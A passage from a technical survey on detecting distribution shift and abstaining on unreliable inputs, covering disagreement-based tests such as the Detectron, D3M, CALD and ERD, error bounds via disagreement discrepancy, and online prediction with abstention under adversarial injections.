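The false alarm limit still holds when this happens, because the calibration runs overfit in the same way, but the test can no longer detect shifts. The user can spot the problem in the calibration results, since disagreement rates near 100% on inputs from P leave no room for a higher rate on Q. Choosing the best stopping time is harder, because it would require examples of the shifts that the test is meant to discover.

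Model complexity raises the same problem. The classifier has to be complex enough to single out the test inputs without changing its answers on training inputs, but not so complex that it can contradict h anywhere. Rejectron's theorem expresses this trade-off through d. The Detectron has no such formula, so users have to choose the model, the number of training steps and the ensemble size by experiment.

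### A mismatch between the loss and disagreement

When there are more than two classes, minimising the disagreement cross-entropy together with the usual cross-entropy may not produce the classifier that disagrees most. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proved that this is true even with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier.

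As the tissue example shows, averaging over the other classes favours predictions that spread probability evenly over them, and this can affect the loss more than disagreement does. Marchant and colleagues replace the loss with −ln(1 − p_y), which depends only on the total probability of the other classes. In the table below, h's label is again "healthy".

| Healthy, benign, malignant | Top label | Disagreement cross-entropy | −ln(1 − p_y) |
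|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | healthy | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | benign | 1.26 | 0.11 |

The prediction in the top row still agrees with h, yet it has the lower disagreement cross-entropy. The replacement loss ranks the two predictions correctly. With two classes the two losses are identical, so the flaw doesn't affect binary tasks.

The proof considers a single input x that both P and Q can produce, where a is the weight on keeping h's label and b is the weight on changing it. If we count errors, the best choice is to disagree with h whenever b is greater than a. The combined cross-entropies, however, are lowest when the classifier gives h's label probability a/(a + b) and splits the rest equally among the other K − 1 classes. With K = 5, a = 1 and b = 2, h's label gets 1/3 and each other label gets 1/6, so the classifier still agrees with h. The two criteria lead to different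 choices whenever a/b lies between 1/(K − 1) and 1.

The Detectron sets λ so that all the test inputs together count about as much as one training example. With N training examples and five classes, the mismatch therefore affects inputs that are roughly N to 4N times as likely under Q as under P. This range is narrow, and the theorem concerns an ideal classifier that can treat every input separately, so the theorem gives little information about the effect in practice.

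Marchant and colleagues measured that effect with the heart disease data, using five levels of severity instead of the original two classes. They trained boosted decision trees with each loss, repeated each test 500 times, and measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted sample is rated more suspicious than an unshifted one. The new loss raised the area from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten test inputs, from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20, and from 0.995 to 1.000 with 50. This is strong evidence for that dataset, but they didn't test shift detection on any others.

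They also tested the new loss on a related problem. In 2023, Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg showed how to bound h's error on unlabelled test data. Their bound is the sum of h's error on training data, an allowance for sampling, and the largest extra disagreement that another classifier can reach on the test data. If the search for that classifier doesn't find the largest disagreement, the bound may be too low, just as Rejectron may stop too soon with an approximate ERM.

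The new loss found the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shifts and models. Its advantage was greater when an attacker had altered some of the test images. But when the user asked for high confidence, bounds computed with either loss failed more often than they should have.

### Monitoring without the training data

Each time the Detectron examines a new sample, it needs the original training data and has to train new classifiers. Hospitals may be unable to keep patient records for this purpose, and small devices may lack the computing power. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues designed D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) to avoid both requirements.

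D3M replaces the last layer of a neural network with a Bayesian one, which gives a probability distribution over each input's raw scores instead of fixed values. For each sample of test inputs, D3M draws many sets of scores from these distributions and turns each set into labels. It records the largest disagreement rate between any set of labels and the base model's predictions, then compares this rate with the results for held-out samples from P. After the initial training and calibration, this requires only running the model and drawing random numbers.

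This saving makes the search for disagreement weaker. The Detectron trains a classifier to disagree, whereas D3M relies on whatever disagreement its random draws produce. Because only the last layer varies, most draws agree with the base model. To get more variety, D3M flattens the probabilities and samples each label from them instead of taking the most likely one. The resulting statistic depends heavily on how uncertain the base model is, so D3M may miss a cluster of inputs on which the model is confidently wrong.

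| Shift | Detectron (disagreement), 10 / 20 / 50 inputs | D3M, 10 / 20 / 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.89 / 0.93 / 0.99 |
| UCI heart disease | 0.24 / 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.38 / 0.25 / 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.83 | 0.40 / 0.45 / 0.74 |

The comparison favours D3M, because it was allowed a false alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron was allowed 5%. Even so, D3M has the higher detection rate in only three of the nine comparisons. Its results on heart disease also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 at 50 inputs. But D3M takes little compute to run and doesn't need stored training data.

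Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also applied D3M to models that use hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change. The first result matters more in daily use, because staff soon ignore a monitor that reacts to every harmless change.

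### Harmless shifts and tabular foundation models

Some newer classifiers aren't trained on the user's data. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN is trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets. It takes the user's labelled table and the new rows as input, and predicts the new rows' labels in a single pass. The Detectron usually trains further copies of h, which doesn't suit such models.

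*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapted the disagreement cross-entropy for PFNs in a method called CALD. CALD briefly trains only the decoder, the model's final part, to contradict the model's own predictions on the test inputs while staying correct on labelled "anchor" inputs from P. It then measures the loss on the anchors instead of counting disagreements.

If the test inputs resemble the anchors, contradicting the predictions on the test inputs makes it harder for the decoder to stay correct on the anchors, so the anchor loss stays high. The loss falls when the two groups are very different, because the decoder can then do both. CALD raises an alarm when the anchor loss is lower than in almost all calibration runs.

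Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, using samples of 128 test inputs. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points. With the better of the two models for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of shifted samples on six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% on the seventh, heart disease. They compared CALD with 15 methods that need no extra training, but their main results don't include the Detectron or D3M.

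CALD's results depended heavily on the choice of model. On Camelyon17, it detected 19% of shifted samples with TabPFN and 100% with TabICL, whose decoder is about ten times as large. The researchers think the smaller decoder lacks the flexibility to separate subtle groups. On a harmless shift in census data, however, TabPFN did better: CALD correctly raised no alarm 98% of the time, compared with 42% for TabICL.

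False alarms on harmless shifts remain common. On bank marketing data, CALD raised an alarm at least 98% of the time. That shift lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, close to the cutoff, so many users would welcome the alarm. The alarms are harder to justify on data about hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, where CALD raised one at least 92% of the time even though accuracy was 2.3 points higher on the shifted data.

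The paper proves that a monitor of this kind can't avoid all such mistakes. Whether a shift does harm depends on how many test inputs fall in the region where the model is wrong. CALD can't locate that region without test labels, and its statistic responds to changes anywhere in the input space.

CALD's theorems also cover less than its experiments. One shows that the anchor loss is lower for sufficiently extreme shifts, but its condition didn't hold on any of the ten benchmarks checked. Another limits the false alarm rate to 5% plus 1/(K + 1) for K calibration runs, or about 7% for K = 50. This theorem requires settings fixed in advance, but the main experiments chose the learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data. A fixed learning rate gave similar detection on average, with false alarm rates close to the limit.

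### Repeated tests on a stream

The 5% limit also applies only to a single test. If a hospital checks a new sample every day and nothing changes, it should expect a false alarm about every 20 days. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A stricter threshold for each test would cause fewer false alarms but delay the detection of real shifts.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead treats monitoring as one continuing test. Its method tracks a model's expected loss over time and raises an alarm when the loss rises too far above its level on the original data, aiming to detect harmful changes as soon as possible while limiting false alarms. This targets harm directly, whereas the Detectron infers possible harm from how easily other classifiers disagree with h.

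## Rejecting individual inputs with neural networks trained to disagree

The Detectron tests a sample as a whole, but a hospital that wants to keep most of h's predictions needs to know which scans to reject. Rejectron's guarantees don't help with large neural networks, so only experiments can show whether training them to disagree identifies the right inputs to reject.

### How ordinary ensembles can be wrong together

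A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, often five, that learn from the same labelled data but start from different random settings. The ensemble averages the probabilities the networks assign to each class and usually rejects an input if the highest average is below a threshold.

This training does not encourage the networks to differ on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose five networks learn to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then receive a 7. If all five have learned that a long stroke means 1, they may all give the label 1 a probability of 0.95, in which case the ensemble accepts the input. Other networks that fit the training data would label the same image 2 or 3, but training from five random starting points may not produce any of them. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, trained small networks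 from different starting points on two-dimensional data and often got very similar classifiers.

Researchers are still improving the rejection rules for such ensembles. In *DEGRE* (AAAI 2026), Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues train a small extra network to predict whether the ensemble's answer is wrong. For each input, this network receives the highest average probability and the entropy of the average probabilities. It learns from labelled validation images, for which the ensemble's mistakes are known.

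On twelve collections of medical images, the extra network lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 68.2%. This area is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all acceptance rates. Some individual results rest on little data. On head scans, the area fell from 0.0334 to 0.0089 with five networks, but the published percentages suggest a test set of only about 30 scans. At the chosen thresholds, both methods seem to have accepted two wrong answers.

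The extra network can't solve the problem of the 7, because it receives only the averaged probabilities. If the ensemble gives a 7 and a genuine 1 the same probabilities, the extra network must treat them alike. Its rule is also fixed before any test inputs arrive, so a spammer can still defeat it by repeating one successful image.

### Giving the whole batch an arbitrary label

Țifrea and colleagues use the unlabelled batch to make the networks disagree. Their method, called ERD for "ensembles with regularized disagreement", looks for inputs from classes that were missing from the training data. They imagine a hospital that runs it at the end of each week on that week's X-rays, to look for a new disease. It works as follows:

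1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. Choose one of the known labels and give it to every input in the unlabelled batch, whether or not it is right.
3. Train a copy of the classifier further on the labelled data and this batch together, and keep the version with the highest accuracy on held-out labelled inputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a different label for each new copy. Three copies are usually enough.
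5. Reject an input if the copies' probabilities for it are far apart.

Suppose the labelled data contain the digits 0 to 4, and the batch contains some 3s and some 7s. One copy of the network trains with the whole batch labelled 0, another with it labelled 1, and a third with it labelled 2. For the 3s, these labels conflict with thousands of correctly labelled 3s. Neural networks tend to learn such contradictory labels late in training, so copies whose training stops early still classify the 3s correctly. But the labelled data contain no 7s to contradict the arbitrary labels, so the three copies classify the 7s as 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

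If training goes on too long, the copies also memorise the arbitrary labels of the 3s and disagree about familiar inputs. The Detectron has the same problem. In one experiment with photographs of house numbers, held-out accuracy began to fall after seven passes through the data, and the researchers used this drop to decide when to stop.

The score in step 5 is the average total variation distance between the predictions of each pair of copies. With three classes, suppose each copy gives a new input a probability of 0.9 for its own arbitrary label and 0.05 for each of the others. Every pair is then 0.85 apart, so the score is 0.85. If all three copies give each class a probability of one third, the score is 0. The average probabilities are one third in both cases, so their entropy can't distinguish disagreement from shared uncertainty.

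This choice of score matters only if the networks really differ. In tests on six pairs of known and new image classes, replacing the entropy with the pairwise score raised ERD's average area under the ROC curve from 0.77 to 0.94. For ordinary ensembles, the same change lowered it from 0.87 to 0.86.

### How ERD differs from Rejectron's search

ERD works with any number of classes because it doesn't require an alternative to h's label for each input. With two classes and two copies, it resembles one round of URejectron. One copy is trained to output 0 on the batch and the other to output 1, and the method rejects inputs on which they differ. Both copies must also fit the training labels, unlike URejectron's pairs.

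Unlike Rejectron, ERD does not repeat the search after rejecting some inputs. In the interval example with clusters at 3.5 and 7.5, an interval trained to answer 1 on the batch could cover only one cluster without covering training inputs, so Rejectron finds the other in its next round. A neural network is flexible enough to cover both at once, but it can also contradict the correct labels of familiar inputs. ERD relies on early stopping to prevent this, where Rejectron uses the weight Λ.

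Țifrea and colleagues prove that, if the inputs form well-separated clusters of similar size, there is a time to stop training a two-layer network when it gives the arbitrary label to the new classes and the correct labels to the familiar ones. With ten classes, the theorem holds only if at most one label in 36 is wrong within each cluster. One of their experiments used 40,000 labelled images of ten classes and a batch that included another 5,000 images of those classes, so about one in nine images had a wrong label in most of the familiar classes. The method still worked, although the theorem doesn't cover this case. The theorem also doesn't limit errors for an arbitrary Q, as Rejectron's does.

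### Results on new classes

In most of the tests, half the images in the batch came from known classes and half from new ones. Țifrea and colleagues then measured detection on further images in the same proportions. They compared ERD with many methods, including an ordinary ensemble of five networks and a distinguisher that also used early stopping.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve for telling new-class images from familiar ones. The percentage in brackets is the share of familiar images that the method accepts when its threshold is set to reject 95% of the new-class images.

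| Known classes | New classes | Ordinary ensemble | Distinguisher | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | House numbers | 0.92 (78%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| House numbers 0–4 | House numbers 5–9 | 0.92 (69%) | 0.81 (40%) | 0.95 (73%) |
| Five CIFAR-10 classes | The other five | 0.80 (39%) | 0.85 (43%) | 0.89 (57%) |
| Fifty CIFAR-100 classes | The other fifty | 0.78 (35%) | 0.66 (13%) | 0.81 (41%) |

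These results help answer the first NeurIPS referee's question of whether disagreement adds anything to a distinguisher. It adds nothing when the new images look very different from the old ones, because the distinguisher is already perfect. When the images look similar, ERD is clearly better than the distinguisher at choosing which individual inputs to reject. Țifrea and colleagues suggest that distinguishers perform poorly when the familiar inputs belong to many diverse classes, which fits the distinguisher's poor result on CIFAR-100.

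But to catch 95% of the images from new classes, ERD also has to reject 43% of the images from known classes on CIFAR-10 and 59% on CIFAR-100. A PQ learner that rejected so many examples from P would be of little use.

The tests also measure how well ERD detects new classes, not how well it detects errors. h is always wrong on a new class, because the correct label isn't among its options, but it may still be right after a milder shift. ERD can also detect slightly corrupted versions of familiar photographs, so it may reject some that h would have classified correctly.

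On a set of medical tests with unfamiliar diseases, ERD achieved an average area under the ROC curve of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best competing method. Training the copies took about five minutes on two graphics processors in the main experiments. The method needs a batch with at least a few examples of each new class, so it may miss a single unusual patient and suits a weekly review better than immediate diagnosis.

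### Rejection against small adversarial changes

An adversary can also fool a neural network by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed that researchers can easily overestimate a defence that retrains after receiving the test batch. An attack designed for the old network may fail only because the defender has replaced that network.

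Their own attack imitates the defender by training a network on the altered batch, adjusting the images to fool this network and all the earlier ones, and repeating. One existing defence, which adapts its network to each test input, correctly classified 97.7% of altered handwritten digits under a standard attack but only 0.5% under the new one.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, write that earlier theory on combining test batches with rejection had produced no practical defence for deep learning. Their defence has two steps:

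1. Train a network to classify the training images correctly even after small changes, and to give each test image the same label after small changes.
2. For each test image, search for an even smaller change that would alter the network's answer. Reject the image if the search finds one.

The second step helps because a small adversarial change often moves an image only just across the boundary between two labels. Rejecting images near the boundary catches these images.

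In the main tests, the attacker could change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker knew the data and the method but not the random choices in the defender's retraining. Palumbo and colleagues count it as a success when the defender labels an image correctly or rejects an altered image. They count rejecting an unaltered image as an error.

By this measure, the defence succeeded on 81.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 57.9% of CIFAR-100 images. The best earlier networks reached 71.1% and 42.7%, but they couldn't reject images and faced a different attack. The new defence rejected 11.1% of the CIFAR-10 images, so it may have labelled only 70.5% correctly, about as many as the best earlier network. But it gave fewer wrong answers, at most 18.4% compared with 28.9%.

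Most of this benefit seems to come from rejection rather than from the unlabelled test images. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, the defence succeeded on 73.9% of images when training included the test batch and on 72.5% when it did not. Without rejection, it succeeded on 51.6% in both cases. On handwritten digits, including the test batch lowered the success rate from 97.5% to 96.7%.

The defence also deals with a narrower threat than Rejectron does. If a spammer covers part of an image with a coloured rectangle, the altered image may lie far from any decision boundary, in which case the network will accept it however many copies arrive. The defender must also retrain for every batch, and Palumbo and colleagues consider this suitable mainly when the batch is about as large as the training set.

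### Bounding the error instead of abstaining

Sometimes a user only needs to know whether a classifier is accurate enough to use on the new data. They can check this with the error bound that Marchant and colleagues used to test their loss. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, obtain the bound by training a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with h on training inputs and disagree with h on test inputs. The critic's disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which it disagrees with h on the test inputs minus the rate on the training inputs.

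The method starts from a simple identity. The error rate of h is its rate of disagreement with f, so

error on Q = error on P + (disagreement discrepancy between h and f).

The last term is unknown because f is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy between h and the critic. With n labelled inputs from P and m unlabelled test inputs, none of them used to train the critic, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

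error on Q ≤ (measured error on P) + (critic's measured discrepancy) + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)).

Suppose h is wrong on 5% of the labelled inputs, and the critic disagrees with h on 3% of those inputs and 23% of the test inputs. The discrepancy is 20 percentage points. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the square-root term adds 3.4 points, so the bound is 28.4%. With only 68 test inputs, as in some of the experiments, the square-root term would add about 19 points.

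The bound assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as f's. A powerful network could satisfy this assumption by disagreeing with h on nearly every test input, but the bound would then be close to 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear critics, which use either the features h's network has learned or its final scores for each class. They argue that the true labels are unlikely to be the worst possible ones for h, so a simple critic can usually find at least as much disagreement as f produces.

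This assumption is weaker than Rejectron's in one way. Rejectron requires f to belong to C, whereas here f may be too complex for any linear critic to match. The critic only needs to disagree with h as often as f does, and it may do so on different inputs.

A method that rejects inputs can't rely on the same assumption. In the interval example, the best critic disagrees with h on the cluster at 3.5, which makes up half the batch. If f differs from h on the cluster at 7.5, the true error rate is 20%, and an estimate of 50% is still a valid upper bound. But a user who rejected only the cluster at 3.5 would keep all the errors. Rejectron avoids this by searching again after each rejection.

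Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift, using δ = 0.01. They report separate results for domain-adversarial training, which trains h to produce similar features on training and test inputs. The table compares two versions of the bound with an earlier method that estimates the error from h's confidence.

| Method | How often the true error stayed within the prediction: ordinary / domain-adversarial training | Average gap between prediction and true error, in percentage points |
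|---|---|---|
| Critic using h's features | 100% / 100% | 28.1 / 19.2 |
| Critic using h's final scores | 98.9% / 75.0% | 15.0 / 9.4 |
| Earlier confidence-based estimate | 30.0% / 18.3% | 6.7 / 8.4 |

The critic that uses features is the safest, but its bound is often far too high. If the true error is 10%, a bound of 38% may lead a user to discard a good classifier. The critic that uses final scores gives tighter bounds and rarely fails after ordinary training.

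The critic fails more often after domain-adversarial training, which hides the disagreement it needs to find. A critic with a discrepancy of 40% could be turned into a classifier that tells training inputs from test inputs with 70% accuracy when there are equal numbers of each. Domain-adversarial training penalises features that make such a classifier possible, so the critic may find little disagreement even where h is wrong. The same could happen to any method that searches for disagreement in features trained this way.

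Marchant and colleagues also tested the bound against an attacker who altered test images to raise the true error above the predicted limit. They concluded that the bound's assumption may not always hold in practice. A user can't check this assumption without test labels, so the bound is less secure when someone has a reason to defeat it.

### What the neural tests show about Rejectron

Several papers report results for Rejectron or URejectron with neural networks, but the tests described here all use a simplified version. Goldwasser and colleagues used a distinguisher in their handwriting experiment. Chen and colleagues used the same implementation for traffic signs, where it at least caught the images altered by one standard attack.

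Palumbo and colleagues also tested a classifier combined with a distinguisher, which they called Rejectron. Against an attack designed for this combination, Rejectron succeeded on 72.1% of handwritten digits but only 14.5% of CIFAR-10 images. The best threshold for CIFAR-10 rejected nothing. Stricter thresholds rejected almost every image, and the success rate fell close to zero. It could fall that far because the attacker could leave an image unaltered, and rejecting an unaltered image counted as an error.

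The CIFAR-10 result shows that a neural distinguisher can fail badly. A large network can memorise which images belong to the test batch, even when they come from P, and then reject them needlessly. Rejectron's theorem gives no useful limit for networks this large, so, as with the traffic signs, the result doesn't contradict it.

We can learn much less from the CIFAR-10 result about Rejectron's search for disagreement. A distinguisher has to recognise altered images as altered, which may be difficult when the changes are tiny, whereas a disagreeing classifier only has to label them differently from h while still fitting the training data. If h is wrong on many of the altered images, f is such a classifier, so an exact search would find one. These experiments don't show whether ordinary training would also find one.

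ERD provides better evidence that neural networks can use disagreement to choose individual inputs to reject, since it outperforms a distinguisher on all three of the harder tests in the table. But ERD doesn't compare its copies with h, search in rounds or stop at a chosen ε. A direct test of Rejectron would need to do all three and compare the results with those of a distinguisher with the same architecture.

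## Extensions to numerical predictions, streams of inputs and sequences of actions

Rejectron sorts a batch of inputs into two classes. Its central idea, comparing h with the other members of the version space, also works for predicting numbers, for answering inputs one at a time, and for programs that take a series of actions.

### A fixed price for abstaining

In Kalai and Kanade's model, each abstention adds α to the loss and each error adds 1. For example, if we treat a second reading by a radiologist as a fifth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, α is 0.2.

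Their learner gives each test input xᵢ a probability aᵢ of abstaining. If g is the true classifier, the average loss on the batch is

(1/n) × (sum over all test inputs of α × aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) × errorᵢ),

where errorᵢ is 1 if g and h differ on xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The learner chooses the probabilities that make the highest loss over the version space as low as possible, a method called Min-Max Abstention.

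In the earlier interval example, all ten training labels are 0, h predicts 0 everywhere, and the test inputs include five at 3.5, two at 7.5 and one at 5.5. Any other interval that fits the training data lies inside a single gap, so h can be wrong at only one of these three places. Suppose each error adds 1 to the loss and each abstention adds α = 0.4. If the learner always answers, it could make five errors, all at 3.5. Each abstention there prevents one possible error, so the learner abstains on three of these inputs, leaving two answers at 3.5 and two at 7.5. To lower the worst case to one error, it must then abstain once at both places, which adds 0.8 to the loss but prevents an error that would add 1. One answer now remains at each of the three places. Preventing the last possible error would require abstaining on all three, which would add 1.2, so the learner stops.

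The learner therefore abstains with probability 0.8 on each input at 3.5 and 0.5 on each input at 7.5, and always answers at 5.5. Its worst-case loss is (5 × 0.4 + 1)/10 = 0.3. Rejectron with ε = 0.15 rejected all seven inputs at 3.5 and 7.5, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.38 when α = 0.4. With α = 0.2, the last step would add only 0.6 in abstention loss, and the learner would abstain on all eight disputed inputs.

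The loss guarantee follows from a comparison with a better-informed learner. Suppose an adversary has replaced some of the test inputs, and imagine a learner that knows which ones. It could abstain on exactly those and answer the rest. Its loss would be α times the share of replaced inputs, plus the ordinary error on inputs from P. The real learner can't identify the replaced inputs, but this choice is among those it considers, and it picks the one with the lowest worst-case loss. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every batch the adversary could submit,

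loss ≤ α × (share of inputs replaced) + (2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

With d = 10, n = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.2, an adversary who replaces 30% of the batch can cause a loss of at most 6.4%. Rejectron's guarantee in the same case allows an error rate of 5.9% and a rejection rate of about 36%, for a total loss of about 13%. The same comparison, with total variation distance instead of the share of the batch replaced, gives the earlier limit on average loss for a test distribution Q.

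Computing the abstention probabilities requires an exact ERM, as Rejectron does. For any proposed set of probabilities, one ERM call finds a member of the version space with nearly the highest loss. The call uses an artificial dataset like Rejectron's, but with fewer copies of the test inputs on which the learner is more likely to abstain. A standard optimisation method then adjusts the probabilities and repeats the search. This takes a number of ERM calls polynomial in n, whereas Rejectron needs at most 1/ε + 2.

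### Linear regression

The same principle applies when the prediction is a number. Kalai and Kanade consider linear regression, where the average label of an input x is w · x for some unknown vector w. Both w and x have length at most 1, and labels lie between −1 and 1. The loss for answering is the squared difference between the prediction and w · x, and the loss for abstaining is again α.

Suppose a model predicts how well patients will respond to a treatment from the severity of their illness, x₁, and a risk score, x₂. The trial excluded risky patients, so x₂ = 0 throughout the training data. With enough data, the learner finds that the coefficient of x₁ is 0.5, but it learns nothing about the coefficient of x₂, which could be anything from −0.87 to 0.87 within the limit on the length of the weight vector w. Let h predict 0.5x₁. For a patient with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.8, h predicts 0.3,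 but the true value could be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.99, so the squared error could be as large as 0.48. For a patient with x₂ = 0.1, it is at most 0.0075. If α = 0.1, the learner should answer for patients whose risk score is below about 0.37 and abstain for the rest.

Two steps of the classification method fail here. The labels are noisy, so no linear function fits them exactly, and the learner instead considers every linear function whose predictions are close to h's on the training inputs. The learner also can't flip a label, because a number such as 0.3 has no opposite.

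The learner must instead find the linear function that stays close to h on the training inputs but differs most from it on the accepted test inputs. Maximising a squared difference is intractable for many classes, but for linear functions it is the Celis-Dennis-Tapia problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. The whole method therefore runs in polynomial time without assuming an ERM. The average loss is at most α times the total variation distance plus a term of order log n/√n, with an unspecified constant.

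### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Min-Max Abstention still needs a batch of test inputs. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a learner that must respond to each input before the next one arrives.

At the start, an adversary fixes P and a target f in C. In each of T rounds, it either has an input drawn from P or inserts one of its own, and it must choose before seeing the draw. The learner predicts a label or abstains, then sees the correct label, but is not told whether the input was drawn from P. Errors count in every round, but abstentions count only on inputs drawn from P.

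*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) describes this setting as the online version of PQ learning. It is harder because the past data may contain inserted inputs and the learner has to judge each new input alone, but easier because the learner finds out the correct label even after abstaining. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that predicts which branch a program will take and starts work on it early. A wrong prediction wastes work, but if the processor waits, it soon finds out which branch is correct anyway.

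The unanimity rule still works well for thresholds. Inserted inputs don't make it abstain more often on genuine ones, because the inserted inputs' labels are correct and can only narrow the gap around the cutoff.

For intervals, the unanimity rule can abstain forever, but Goel and colleagues give an alternative. If the nearest past inputs on both sides have the same label, the learner predicts that label. Otherwise it abstains. With a single interval, and treating the far ends of the line as 0, this rule makes at most one error, which is to predict 0 inside the interval before any input from it has appeared. After that, it abstains only near the interval's two ends. At most four of the n genuine inputs so far lie next to an end, and the newest is no more likely than any other to be one of them. The chance of abstaining on it is therefore at most 4/n, so the expected number of abstentions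 on genuine inputs over 1,000 rounds is below 30.

### What knowledge of P buys

For a general class, Goel and colleagues first assume that the learner knows P. Call a set of inputs free if the classifiers that fit the labels so far can still label it in every possible way. (The usual term is "shattered".) Let ρₖ be the probability that k fresh draws from P form a free set. The learner starts with k = d and treats each new input x as follows:

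1. Calculate what ρₖ would become if x had label 0, and what it would become if x had label 1.
2. If both values are at least 60% of the current ρₖ, abstain.
3. Otherwise predict the label that gives the larger value.
4. Once ρₖ falls to 1/Tᵏ or below, reduce k by one. When k reaches 1, answer only if all the remaining classifiers agree.

Every wrong prediction in step 3 reduces ρₖ by at least 40%, which limits the number of errors. Genuine inputs rarely cause an abstention in step 2. If both labels for x leave many free sets of size k, many of these sets remain free when x is added. But by the time the learner uses sets of size k, sets of k + 1 draws from P are almost never free, so this rarely happens when x is also drawn from P. An inserted input may well cause an abstention, but the learner is not penalized for it.

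This learner makes at most about d² log T errors and abstains on at most 6d genuine inputs on average. With d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, these bounds are roughly 1,400 errors and 60 abstentions on genuine inputs, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

Blanchard and colleagues improved both limits by summing the probabilities for all values of k, weighted by βᵏ, instead of working through the values one at a time. This sum starts below (1 + β)^d and can't fall below 1 while f remains a candidate. Each error reduces the sum by at least a quarter, so there are at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) errors. The expected number of abstentions on genuine inputs is at most 2T/β. Setting β = T in the same example gives at most 480 errors and, on average, at most two such abstentions.

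A learner that doesn't know P can't calculate ρₖ, and estimating it from past inputs is unsafe because the adversary may have inserted most of them. Edelman and Goel proved that not knowing P worsens a learner's performance even when d = 1. In their construction, the inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each classifier gives label 1 to the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf.

Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, divided into 100 blocks of 100. Within each block, the inputs are drawn at random from the 100 children of a node on the path, exactly one of which is also on the path. One block, picked at random, consists of genuine inputs, and the adversary inserts the inputs in the other 99. If the learner abstains, there is a 1% chance that the input was genuine and the abstention counts. If it predicts 0 for a child it has not seen before, there is about a 1% chance that it is wrong. Both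 choices carry a risk, so the expected total of errors and counted abstentions is of order 100, the square root of T. A learner that knows P can recognise the genuine block, so it can abstain without penalty in the other 99 and predict 0 in the genuine one until it sees the child with label 1.

The table compares the main results, omitting constants and, where P is unknown, logarithmic factors. The user chooses α, which is an exponent here rather than a penalty.

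| Source | Knowledge of P | Classes and adversary | Errors | Abstentions on genuine inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | known | any class, adversary may react | d² log T | d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | known | any class, adversary may react | d log T | at most 2 |
| Edelman and Goel | unknown | straight lines in the plane, adversary may react | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* | unknown | any class, inserted inputs fixed in advance | T^(3α) | d²T^(1−α) |
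| Blanchard and colleagues | unknown | any class, inserted inputs fixed in advance | T^α | dT^(1−α) |

The result for straight lines contrasts with a 2021 paper that Edelman and Goel cite, in which Avrim Blum and others showed that an attacker can make a learner of straight lines misclassify a chosen test input by adding correctly labelled training examples. In a stream, the attacker may need to insert many examples to cause one such error, so the total number of errors can stay low.

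The last row of the table matches a lower bound, so no learner can do better in general by more than a constant factor. The learner finds the subsets of past inputs that the class could still label in every possible way if all the other past labels stayed fixed. It gives less weight to larger subsets and more weight to inputs from earlier rounds, then applies almost the same abstention rule as the version for known P. Genuine inputs arrive in random order, and only a few positions in the history would have caused an abstention, so the newest genuine input is unlikely to be in one of them.

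The constants make the guarantees weaker than they appear in the table. With d = 10, a million rounds and the settings that balance the two totals, the theorem's bound is about 21,500 errors, compared with 480 when P is known. If the adversary can react to the learner, Blanchard and colleagues prove a guarantee only for some classes. For linear classifiers with p features, the bound includes a factor of p⁵ log⁵ T. With ten features, this factor alone is far larger than a million, so the bound is vacuous for a stream of that length.

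### Wrong labels in a stream

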